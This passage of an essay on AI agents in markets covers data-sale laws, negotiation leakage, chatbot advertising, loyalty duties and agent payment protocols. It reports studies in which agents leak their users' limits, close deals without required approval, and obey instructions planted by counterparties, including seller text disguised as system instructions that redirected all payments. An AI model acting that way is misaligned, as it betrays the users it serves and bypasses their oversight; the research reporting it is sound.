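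Disclosing one person's data can also help others. In *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, Sun (2026) models a seller who uses data about one customer to set prices for similar ones. Suppose an insurer can offer Maya a policy for $300 or $100. The higher price earns more on average only if the chance that she would accept it is above one in three. If data about Lena, a similar customer, lowers the insurer's estimate of that chance from 37.5% to 30%, Maya's price drops to $100. If the data instead raises the estimate, she may lose a discount she already had.

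Sun concludes that each customer should be able to veto the use of someone else's record in setting her own price, which does better in the model than a ban or no rule. In practice, an insurer might treat a veto as a sign that the customer would pay $300. Connecticut and Maryland instead forbid businesses to use personal data to set personalised prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Leapfrog California on Privacy Law* (2026). Such a ban protects Maya from the higher price but also prevents her from getting the lower one.

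### Bans that consent cannot lift

Most US states with privacy laws let companies collect sensitive data from people who opt in, according to Bloomberg Government's *Protecting Geolocation Data Emerges as State Privacy Priority*. Maryland's stricter *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* forbids companies to sell sensitive data even with the person's consent. Sensitive data includes health, religion, immigration status, genetic data, and a person's location to within 1,750 feet. The ban covers exchanges for anything of value, not just money, and has applied to data processing since April 2026 (JD Supra's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act* (2024)).

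However, the Maryland act doesn't count a disclosure as a sale when the consumer directs the company to make it. Dana's agent could tell her phone company to send her location history to a buyer, who would then pay Dana. The buyer might still break the law, because a company may collect sensitive data only if strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested. But a business that holds data on fewer than 10,000 Marylanders is exempt.

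Under Illinois law (*740 ILCS 14/15*), a private entity that holds biometric data, such as fingerprints, may disclose it with the person's consent, but may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" it. With a member's consent, a gym could share her fingerprint with another gym for free, but it could not charge a fee even if she agreed. Many countries treat kidneys similarly, allowing people to donate them but not sell them.

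Virginia has banned the sale of precise location data since July 2026, but it defines a sale as an exchange for money, as Proskauer's *Virginia Expands VCDPA with Ban on Sale of Precise Consumer Geolocation Data* (2026) points out. A company could apparently still swap location data for another firm's customer list. Agents are good at finding such swaps, so Maryland's wording should be harder to evade.

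Oregon's ban on selling location data took effect in January (Bloomberg Law, *Virginia Joins Oregon, Maryland With Geolocation Data Sale Ban*, 2026), and Connecticut's in October (Venable, *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update*, 2026). *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026) also lists New Jersey among the states with new limits.

These bans are hard to enforce because people rarely find out that someone has sold their data. In August 2026, civil rights and privacy groups filed a complaint accusing seven companies of breaking Maryland's law (CBS News, *Coalition alleges companies are violating Maryland's new data privacy law*). The groups allege that data brokers sell data to police and federal immigration agencies (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*).

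Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred data brokers, on national security grounds, from selling Americans' sensitive data in bulk to buyers linked to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Bulk means, for example, the genomes of more than 100 people or the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, even if the broker has removed the names. Consent is no exception here either, which makes sense because the harm falls on others. A thousand location histories could reveal the routine of a military base even if every soldier had agreed to the sale.

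But the rule doesn't count a buyer's collection of data directly from the people it describes as brokerage. Approaching thousands of people one by one used to be expensive, so limiting brokers was mostly enough to keep foreign buyers from assembling large data sets. If personal agents answer offers automatically, a foreign buyer could assemble the same data set from individual sellers.

| Rule | What it forbids | Can the person's consent lift it? |
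|---|---|---|
| Maryland, sensitive data | Companies selling it for anything of value | No, but she can direct a company to disclose it |
| Illinois, biometric data | Holders profiting from it | No, but she can agree to unpaid disclosure |
| Virginia, precise location | Companies selling it for money | No |
| Most other states with privacy laws, sensitive data | Collecting it without permission | Yes |
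| US bulk data rule | Brokers selling it to buyers linked to six countries | No |

### Paying with data in Europe

The EU permits something close to a sale of personal data, although its 2019 directive on digital content states that "personal data cannot be considered as a commodity". The directive protects consumers who get a service in return for their data. If the service doesn't work, they can demand a repair or end the contract, much as if they had paid money.

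Under EU privacy law, people can accept benefits in return for letting a company use their data, but they cannot give up the right to withdraw their consent at any time. Someone who has exchanged data for a service can still stop the company from using that data, so what the company gets is closer to a revocable lease than to ownership.

The hardest case is a company that charges people for refusing to let it use their data. In November 2023, Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram to accept personalised advertising or pay for a version without ads, at €9.99 a month on the web. Meta could cite a ruling from that July by the EU's highest court, which said that a company might offer people who refuse an equivalent service "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

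The board of EU privacy regulators said in April 2024 that large platforms usually can't get valid consent if users can only agree to tracking for personalised ads or pay a fee. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for offering only that choice, under the Digital Markets Act, which sets extra rules for the largest platforms. Meta had already added a free version with less personalised ads, and it later agreed to offer users a revised choice from January 2026.

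Meta's defenders can say that it has to cover its costs, that newspapers charge too, and that anyone who minds personalised ads less than paying €9.99 a month gains from the offer. A critic can reply that people who need to be where their friends are can't easily leave, and that a fundamental right shouldn't depend on having €120 a year to spare.

The twins' case suggests another problem with the fee. A subscriber protects only what her own data would add, while her friends' data still helps the company predict her. If Lena refused and Maya sold, Lena would keep only 22.2 of the 62.7 points that the company would otherwise learn private. People may decline to pay for privacy because the fee protects so little, and the company could wrongly conclude that they don't care about it.

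### Should people be paid for their data?

Companies earn a lot from data that people supply for free, so paying those people seems fair. Payment might also encourage people to share useful data that they otherwise wouldn't, such as the records of people with a rare disease. Acemoglu and colleagues cite several economists who think markets produce too little data sharing. They also cite others, including Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who have argued that data markets could balance privacy against the benefits to society.

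But a fair price is hard to reach when each person negotiates separately. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, imagine a bank that offers customers a small discount for letting its app track what they do in other apps. The discount seems reasonable because one customer's data is worth little by itself. Once enough customers have accepted, the bank can learn much about their lives and earn far more than it paid.

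Pasquale and Carter suggest requiring companies to pay people at least 66% of their data's expected value, a starting figure they take from Posner and Weyl. They admit that companies would hire experts to argue that the data was worth very little.

A minimum share also doesn't address the harm that sellers do to each other. In the twins' case, the data is worth $125.40 to the company, so a 66% minimum would be $82.76. The twins already get $88.80 between them, so the rule would change nothing and leave each of them $81 worse off. To compensate them fully, the company would have to pay twice what the data is worth to it. A minimum share makes more sense where people don't much mind sharing and mainly object that the company keeps nearly all the profit.

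### What bargaining agents give away

An agent needs private information to do its job. If Dana wants to sell a bicycle, her agent has to know the lowest price she will take, and it helps to know that she is moving on Friday. Both facts would also help the buyer's agent negotiate a lower price.

In *MAGPIE* (2025), Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues had AI agents negotiate 200 invented cases in groups of three to seven. Every agent had private facts that mattered to the outcome, such as a deadline. In one of the two conditions compared, the researchers told the agents which facts to keep secret and the consequences of revealing them. They then used another model to judge which secrets a reader could infer, at least in part, from each conversation.

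| Model | Secrets revealed without a warning | Secrets revealed after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

The warning slightly reduced leaks from every model. Most leaks were hints rather than plain statements. GPT-5, for example, fully revealed 5% of its secrets after a warning and partly revealed another 20%. All these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may leak less.

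In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 openly available models in 18 kinds of dispute and sale, from hospital bills to sublets. Each agent had a limit it was not allowed to go beyond, and could use one turn to privately ask its simulated user for approval. The models disclosed the user's limit in 2–80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In 2–23%, they accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval. When the other side's message contained a planted instruction, such as a request for identity details, the models obeyed it 5–57% of the time.

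Closing deals was a poor sign of loyalty. Across all the models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty to the user.

Liu also measured how much disclosure reduces a user's gain. A simple rule-based agent that disclosed no private information captured 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the user's limit, the agent's share fell to zero. This is a worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the stated limit and never improve on it. Language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, but a firm that bargains with thousands of customers could easily write software that exploits it.

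Liu tested remedies on only one model, and neither better prompts nor a check written in code made the agent much more faithful overall. Liu ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, so the results may understate what the models could do.

An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. Suppose Dana's agent asks $100 for the bicycle, then $90, $85 and $82.50. Each concession is half the previous one, so a buyer can work out that the price is approaching $80. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) proposes agents that run on a person's own device, but notes that the timing and pattern of offers could still reveal how close an agent is to its limit.

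An agent can make its private limits harder to guess by varying its offers unpredictably. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, designed a policy that does this while still moving towards a deal. The policy doesn't protect an agent that states its limit, but in 3,000 simulated negotiations it cut an adversary's accuracy in guessing private limits by 43–50% and kept both the success rate and the value of the deals above 90%.

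### Leaking and trading

An agent leaks data when it reveals something its principal hasn't agreed to reveal. If Dana's agent mentions without her permission that she is moving on Friday, she will probably get less for the bicycle. An agent trades data when it has the authority to reveal something and gets something in return, such as a $10 discount on a van for sharing Dana's moving date.

Leaks and sales of personal data need different remedies. A more careful agent would leak less but trade just as much, and the twins' losses came entirely from trades that both of them accepted. A ban on selling data would not stop an agent from giving it away.

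Some disclosures are harder to classify. A shop's agent might offer Dana 10% off and ask in passing whether she has children. If the discount depends on the answer, the shop is trading the discount for personal data, but her agent may treat the question as small talk. An agent that refused to reveal anything would also serve its user badly. In Liu's tests, sharing a receipt could improve a refund offer, and most people would want their agent to share it. Proofs that reveal only the information a trade needs could make such choices easier.

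### Can a standing instruction count as consent?

Suppose Dana tells her agent to make some money from her data, and it licenses her shopping receipts to a market research company. Whether she has legally agreed to the license depends on which body of law applies.

Contract law is fairly permissive about agreements made by electronic agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. Pasquale and Carter note that federal law also recognises such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract.

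Privacy law sets a stricter standard. Maryland's act defines consent as a clear affirmative act that signifies the consumer's specific and informed agreement to have her data processed for a particular purpose. Accepting broad terms of use doesn't count. Dana's instruction was at least as broad, since she named no kind of data and no purpose. A contract could therefore bind her to supply data that the company has no valid consent to use.

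A narrower instruction is more likely to count as valid consent. Suppose Dana tells her agent that it may license her grocery receipts to market researchers for a year, for at least $5 a month, but may never share anything about her health or location. She has then chosen the data and the purpose. In the EU this would probably still fall short, because consent isn't informed unless the person knows which company is asking. Her agent could solve that by showing her the company's name and waiting for her to agree.

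Pasquale and Carter imagine agents that interview a person briefly and then extrapolate to offers she never discussed. That seems reasonable when the agent turns an offer down, but a good guess that she would accept one is not her agreement. An agent that guessed right 95% of the time would still get 100 decisions wrong in a year with 2,000 offers. She would also have little chance of noticing the errors, a problem Satz calls weak agency.

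The law already treats refusing the use of personal data differently from agreeing to it. Maryland lets a consumer appoint an agent, including through a browser setting, to opt out of data sales and targeted advertising, but doesn't give the agent power to consent for her. Illinois lets a "legally authorized representative" consent to disclosing someone's fingerprint, but it would be hard for software to qualify because it isn't a legal person.

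This asymmetry is sensible because an agent that refuses too much only loses Dana a few dollars, and she can change the setting tomorrow, while one that agrees too much gives the buyer a copy of her data. Maryland requires companies to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, and to stop processing the data within 30 days of the withdrawal, but this doesn't erase the conclusions someone has already drawn from it.

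### Agents that carry their own terms

Some people want AI agents to present their users' terms to companies instead of accepting or rejecting the companies' terms. ProjectVRM, which has promoted this idea for nearly twenty years, argues that such agents must belong to the people who use them. It describes today's corporate assistants as "friendly suction cups on the tentacles of giants".

MyTerms, a technical standard from the engineering body IEEE, lets a person's software offer a website one of a short list of standard agreements. One agreement, for example, allows the site to use her data only to provide the service she asked for. The site accepts or declines, and both sides keep a record. The short list makes the terms easy for people to understand and for software to compare, but the standard does not require companies to accept them.

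Pasquale and Carter expect companies to respond by building their own privacy agents, which could play down the risks of bad terms or collect data themselves. App stores might then promote these agents over stricter rivals. They discuss possible safeguards, including licensing, public funding for independent agents, and a legal duty of loyalty to the user. They also suggest forbidding companies from cutting off existing customers who reject new terms. Without such a rule, an agent with strict terms might only get its owner locked out of her accounts.

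Publicly stated terms could also reduce the harm that sellers do to each other. In the original example, where privacy is worth $2 a point, Maya sells for $44.40 only because she expects Lena to sell. If Lena's agent publicly states a term against selling, Maya will want $100, and the company will buy from neither of them. If privacy is worth only $1.50 a point, a public term isn't enough, because the company can profitably offer either twin $75 to drop it. The sisters would need an agreement that neither could leave on her own. If the data came from millions of similar strangers, they would all need such an agreement too.

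## Attention

A van company that has bought the information that Dana is moving on Friday still has to get her to notice its vans. Social networks, search engines and, more recently, chatbots also sell access to her attention. The platform, rather than Dana, sells the chance to put something in front of her when she is likely to look, and she gets a service that costs her no money.

Browne and Watzl (2026), in *The attention market*, describe the good for sale as an ability to influence people's attention. They loosely compare this market to the labour market, in which employers buy an ability to influence what workers do. But unlike a worker, who sells his own labour and knows his wage, Dana is not the seller and does not know what an advertiser paid to reach her.

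### Can autonomy justify the trade?

The usual liberal defence of a market is that a ban overrides the choices of the people who want to trade. Browne and Watzl argue that this defence fails for attention, because attention markets trade in influence over people. The van company pays to make Dana think about its vans when she would otherwise have thought about something else. The better this influence works, the less her own choices determine what she notices. She freely chose the company afterwards, but that doesn't help the defence much, since she could only choose among the companies she had thought of.

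A liberal can reply that people often choose to be influenced. Someone who hires a trainer to nag her about exercise is still using her autonomy. Dana may likewise accept ads in return for a free assistant, and a ban would leave her with a worse assistant or one she has to pay for. People also learn about things they want from ads.

This reply works for some ads. The woman with the trainer knows who is influencing her and why, and she can fire him. A labelled ad in a service that lets users switch ads off comes fairly close to that. A recommendation that a company has secretly paid for doesn't, because Dana can't agree to an influence she doesn't know about. Respect for autonomy can therefore justify selling influence only when people can see it and refuse it, which is often less profitable for the seller.

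*Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* uses harm and weak agency to assess media that people get in exchange for their attention, much as Satz would. Someone who opens an app intending to stay a minute and stays an hour probably misjudged the trade. This objection is strongest against feeds designed to keep people scrolling, and weaker against an assistant that finds someone a van and then stops.

### Three trades that agents make possible

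An AI agent can bring a seller to its user's attention, and it also has to decide which sellers to pay attention to itself. That allows three different trades, or attempts at one:

| What happens | Who gains | Who pays | Does disclosure solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lets a seller interrupt Dana | The seller and the agent's maker | Dana, in time | No, she already sees the interruption |
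| A seller pays for a place in the agent's recommendations | The seller and the agent's maker | Dana, in price or quality, and better sellers who don't pay | Partly |
| Sellers compete to get the agent to consider them | The fastest or most manipulative seller | Dana, and better sellers who are slower | No, there may be no payment to disclose |

Selling access to Dana can be wasteful even if nobody deceives her. Suppose a mortgage broker expects to earn 10 cents from each person it interrupts, and pays the maker of Dana's agent 6 cents to interrupt her. The broker and the maker gain 10 cents between them, but Dana loses time she values at 25 cents. She may still prefer this agent to none, but she would be better off if it let through only the messages worth her time.

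Advertisers also reduce the attention available to each other. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025) treats attention as a common good that companies overexploit. Attention is like a fishery because each extra ad leaves Dana with less of it for everything else, and the advertiser doesn't bear that loss.

### Paying for a place in the recommendations

Suppose three firms can each supply Dana's van at a cost of $150, and she hires whichever one her agent recommends. If the agent recommends the cheapest, the firms undercut each other until the price is close to $150. If it recommends whichever firm pays its maker the most, they have no reason to cut their prices. They can all charge $180 and bid up to $30 for the recommendation. The maker then collects nearly $30, which Dana pays through the higher price. That payment is a kickback unless she has agreed to it.

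Letting sellers pay has some merit. In a 1979 article, Ronald Coase defended payola, the payments that record companies made to get songs on the radio. He saw them as a price for scarce airtime, which a small label could pay to break into the market. A new van company with no reviews could likewise pay to break into its own market. A firm that satisfies more of its customers may also be able to bid more, so bids can carry some information about quality. Since 1960, US law has let radio stations take such payments if they tell listeners.

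But disclosure works less well than one would hope. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. An AI agent may not respond to disclosure as a human adviser does, but its users could easily make the same mistake.

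*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots that worked product ads into their answers in a study of 179 people. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. High ratings for an assistant are therefore poor evidence that advertisers haven't paid to influence its advice.

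Users may be able to protect themselves from sponsored recommendations by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats four earlier experiments on such recommendations, using twelve language models. When the user added a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), the sponsored products lost their advantage in every model. An agent could add such a request automatically whenever it consulted someone else's assistant. But companies that rely on sponsorship could train their models to resist it.

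The exception in *Just Ask for a Table* is a sponsored product that is harmful in itself. Comparison might not help there. If Omar asks an assistant how to get $5,000 by Friday, a table of five ruinous loans will help him choose the least ruinous, but he might have done better to ask the hospital for more time. For products like this, the better remedy is a rule about what companies may advertise.

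### Which assistants carry ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The number of advertisers was 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

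Ads appear only on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out the rules:

- Ads are labelled, usually sit below the answer, and do not influence it. They run on separate systems from the chat model.
- Advertisers never see a user's conversations. They receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.
- OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. It doesn't accept political ads.
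- By default, an ad can depend on the current conversation. If the user has personalisation switched on, it can also depend on past chats and on what ChatGPT remembers about them.
- Users on the Free plan can switch ads off in return for fewer messages and fewer features.

These rules answer much of the objection from autonomy, because users can see the ads and refuse them. Free users can avoid ads by paying, as with Meta's subscription in Europe, or by accepting a lower message limit. Go subscribers have to change plan to avoid them.

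In February, OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that when several ads were eligible, the one most relevant to the conversation would appear first. Its current rules also take advertisers' bids into account. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model works out what the user wants over several messages before an auction takes place.

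Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that commercial incentives could erode the early safeguards, and has compared the situation with Facebook's history, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*. Ranking ads by bid is only weak evidence of such erosion, since search engines have done it for decades. Letting bids affect the answers would be much more worrying. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust, but people might keep trusting biased answers if they couldn't detect the bias.

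In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. Talking to one is like talking to a shop assistant. Dana clicked an ad to reach the agent, so she has good reason to know that it represents the business.

Microsoft put ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic was keeping Claude free of ads when ChatGPT introduced them, according to *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*.

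Putting ads below the answer protects someone who reads the answer before deciding. If Dana's agent books the van itself, there may be no answer to read and nowhere to put a label. Keeping ads separate would then have to mean that no payment affects what the agent buys. OpenAI hasn't faced this problem with the Plus subscribers who received its Dots agent in December, because their plan has no ads.

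### Competing for the agent's attention

Sellers can influence an agent without paying anyone. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents dealt with agents for Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, such as flautas and live music. The customer's agent had to search for businesses, ask them questions, and pay the cheapest one that met every requirement.

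When the search tool returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With a more realistic search tool, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. A seller could exploit this by flooding the market with irrelevant listings so that agents might miss its rivals.

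The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60–100% of the time, and several models almost never chose the third. Even in the market where GPT-4.1 favored the first offer least, it chose that offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. This does the customer no harm if the offers are equally good, but a restaurant may gain more from replying a second sooner than from cutting its prices.

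An offer's speed mattered far more than the business's position in the search results. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. Search engines have long sold the top position on the page, but it would have been worth almost nothing with the better models. A marketplace that wanted to sell an advantage could instead deliver one seller's messages slightly before the others', which customers couldn't notice by looking at a results page.

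Some sellers in the simulation tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. The disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative seller. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the small models.

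These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Disclosure wouldn't help, because a quick reply is already visible and a seller that invents awards won't admit it. Inventing awards is ordinary fraud. An agent could remove most of the reward for speed, which is a design problem, by waiting until several offers had arrived.

### Paying the person who is interrupted

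In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006), Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed making strangers put down a deposit before messaging someone. The recipient sets the amount and can keep the deposit if she doesn't welcome the message. Otherwise, the sender gets it back.

Suppose Dana sets a deposit of $1. A sender who would earn v from a welcome message, and who thinks she will welcome it with probability p, should send it only if pv is greater than (1 − p) × $1. A spammer who earns $50 from one person in a thousand expects to make 5 cents and lose almost $1, so he doesn't write to her. A van company that earns $50 from one person in four expects to make $12.50 and lose 75 cents, so it does.

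Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash argue that a deposit can beat even a perfect spam filter. The filter blocks every message Dana would rather not read, including one worth $5 to the sender that she would happily read for 50 cents. A deposit lets that message through and compensates her.

Dana could also keep the deposit when she liked the message. The deposit would then be a fee, but the van company would still be paying $1 for an expected $12.50. Agents make the scheme more practical because they can handle thousands of tiny payments, but they also make it easier to abuse. An agent could pretend that its user was about to move house, collect deposits from every van company in town, and never show her a message. The deposit makes more sense if Dana can claim it only when the message reaches her. It must also go to her and not to the agent's maker, who would otherwise profit from letting strangers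 contact her.

People are unlikely to earn much from being paid for their attention. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's ad revenue at $1 billion a year and its users at more than 1 billion a week. Split among all those users, the revenue would have been less than a dollar each per year, though it could have been more if only those who saw ads were paid. A deposit is useful mainly because it stops messages. People who need money would also set lower deposits and so receive more junk.

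Belgroun and colleagues propose discouraging the capture of attention with a Pigouvian tax, which makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. The tax could reduce harms that Dana's deposit ignores, for example if a feed that captures millions of people makes it harder for a society to discuss anything. But a government would have to measure the harm. If it simply taxed the time people spend, an hour with a good language tutor would be taxed as much as an hour of pointless videos.

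### A duty of loyalty

Human agents already owe their principals loyalty. An estate agent who is selling Dana's house can't take money from a buyer to recommend a low offer unless Dana knows about the payment and agrees. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that companies should owe a similar duty to people who entrust them with their data. Applied to AI agents, this duty would forbid an agent's maker from profiting by steering Dana to a worse van.

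One difficulty is that most users will waive the duty if a company can put a waiver in its terms of service. Loyal agents may then become expensive or disappear, much as the buyers' right did in the vacuum cleaner example once most buyers had waived it. The duty would need a core that users can't waive. Britain went further with financial advisers, and since 2013 has banned investment providers from paying them commissions on new retail advice, so clients have to pay for the advice themselves. That removes the conflict of interest, but people who can't afford advice may go without.

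In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen made the more basic objection that a company that depends on advertising can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. This seems right for a company whose profits depend on holding people's attention. It is less convincing for one that charges users directly, since law firms also have owners and still owe their clients loyalty.

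Someone also has to detect disloyalty. A single van booking is weak evidence, because the agent may have recommended the firm for its better reviews. But a regulator could give an agent the same thousand requests twice, once with a sponsor and once without, and see whether its choices changed. A human broker would remember the first round, so the regulator couldn't run the same test on one.

### Agents that don't belong to a platform

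A user could avoid the conflict by paying for an agent whose maker sells no ads and runs no shop. Such an agent could look at every van company and ignore the sponsored results. Platforms have a reason to keep it out, since advertisers won't pay to be seen by software that ignores them. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself. It's reasonable to want that, but a platform can have the right to know that a visitor is an agent without having the right to turn it away.

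Independence also costs money. If only richer people pay for independent agents, sellers can aim their sponsored offers at everyone else. A publicly funded basic agent would help here, as it would with bargaining. Independence also doesn't solve the problems in the simulated market, where agents had no sponsors and still accepted the first offer.

### Selling predictions of what people will do

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), expect companies to move from selling attention to selling intentions. People tell assistants about their plans long before they act on them, so an assistant's maker could predict what they will do, influence it, and sell the result to the highest bidder. Doc Searls, who founded ProjectVRM, had used the name "intention economy" in 2012 for nearly the opposite idea, in which customers announce what they want and sellers compete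 to provide it. A van company learns that Dana needs a van in both versions, but in Searls's she decides who learns it and what they learn.

One reason to ban such sales is that a prediction can hurt the person it describes. If a van company buys the prediction that Dana will accept the first quote under $200, it will quote her $199. Laws against selling personal data may not stop this, because the seller worked out something Dana never told it.

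A seller of predictions may also be able to make them come true. Suppose an assistant's maker sells a van company a forecast that Dana has a 70% chance of hiring a van from it, and gets a bonus if she does. The maker then has a reason to have the assistant mention that company more often. Insuring a stranger's life creates a similar problem, since the policyholder profits if the stranger dies, but the assistant talks to Dana every day and so has regular chances to influence her.

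A ban that covers the right cases is hard to write. ChatGPT's advertisers never receive anyone's conversations, but a company that bids to appear when people discuss moving house is already paying for a guess about what they will do. A law that forbade only handing over the prediction would still allow this auction. If the law forbade any use of predictions in advertising, Dana couldn't see an ad for vans when she asked about vans, though that is about the least objectionable kind of ad. A narrower law could allow ads that respond to her current request, but forbid selling predictions about a named person or taking a bonus when they come true. Dana could still tell sellers that she needs a van, and her agent could leave out the part about $200.

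## How a limit can be built into an agent market

A law about selling predictions of what Dana will do could let a company sell them only if she agrees to the price. It could instead let the company sell them without asking her, as long as it pays her a sum set by a court. Or it could forbid the sale even if she wants it.

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed named these forms of protection in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something has to buy it at a price its owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take or damage it if they pay a price that an official sets. Under an inalienability rule, the owner can't sell it even to a willing buyer. All three can protect the same thing. A neighbour who wants Dana's house needs her consent, the government can take it for a road if it compensates her, and the law won't uphold a sale she makes while too drunk to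 understand it.

Calabresi and Melamed thought liability rules were most useful where bargaining is difficult, for instance because a factory's smoke reaches thousands of people. If AI agents make bargaining easy, as Krier expects, that argument for liability rules would be weaker. The case for inalienability would not be, because people who want to ban a trade usually aren't worried that it is too hard to arrange.

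A government can also restrict a trade without banning it. Here is how that might work for medical appointments, such as the early date with a skin specialist that Ruth wants to buy from Dana:

| Limit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Nobody may charge more than $20 | Buyers can pay the rest under another name |
| Licence | Only exchanges that check medical urgency may arrange sales | Licence holders gain from keeping rivals out |
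| Tax | The clinic collects $30 on each sale | Rich patients can still outbid poor ones |
| Exchange in kind only | Patients may swap a date only for another date | Agents can add other favours to the swap |
| Restricted currency | Each patient gets 100 credits a year to bid for dates | Patients may sell their credits for cash |

The best choice depends on the objection. With a $30 tax, the sale goes ahead only if Ruth values the early date at least $30 more than Dana does. The tax prevents trades with small gains, which makes sense if each trade causes the clinic a small, fixed amount of trouble. It doesn't help if the objection is that money decides who sees a doctor. A limit on the number of sales would suit a harm that grows with volume.

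### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a government has banned the sale of appointments, but Ruth tells her agent to get her an earlier one for up to $50. A broker's website offers Dana's appointment for $40. The agent needs a payment protocol to pay for it, meaning the shared technical rules by which agents request, authorise and settle payments.

One such protocol is AP2, which Google announced in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what an agent may buy and on what terms. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase that an agent makes while its user is away. For Ruth, it would go roughly like this:

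1. Her agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists acceptable items and shops. The Payment Mandate can limit the amount, the payees, the dates and how often the agent may pay.
2. Ruth reads both on a screen that no language model controls, and approves them with, say, her fingerprint.
3. The agent assembles an order, and the broker signs it.
4. The agent signs closed versions of both mandates, which cover this one order. A hash, a short code computed from the order, ties them to it.
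5. The company that holds Ruth's card details checks the payment against her limits and issues a payment token.
6. The broker checks the order against her list of items, and its payment processor checks the token and takes the money. Both issue signed receipts.

The closed Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount and the hash, but not the list of items. Ruth's bank can see that she paid a broker $40. If someone later shows the bank an order, the hash can confirm it is the right one, but the bank can't work out the order from the hash. AP2's designers wanted this, because a bank has no need to know what everyone buys. But this makes the broker responsible for checking what it sold, even though it profits from the illegal sale.

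The other protocol, x402, is simpler. Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, created it in 2025, and International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) explains how it works. When an agent requests a paid web page or service, the server replies with error code 402, "Payment Required", a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a transfer, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. A company called a facilitator confirms the payment on a blockchain, and the server releases what the agent requested.

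A sample request in x402's *TypeScript v2 Changelog* lists a price of 80,000 units of USDC, which is 8 cents, and the product description "Text to image generator using AI". The seller writes that description, so Ruth's broker could use the same one and charge $40.

The facilitator compares the transfer with the seller's request. Figment's facilitator rejects a payment that has the wrong amount, token, recipient or network, or that involves a sanctioned address, according to the error codes Figment publishes. None of those codes concerns what the seller is selling. According to Cloudflare, a facilitator doesn't hold the money and only passes on a transfer that the buyer has already signed. Coinbase's *FAQ* says that anyone can run a facilitator, that payments settle in about a second, and that nobody can reverse them. A seller who wants to give a refund has to send a new payment.

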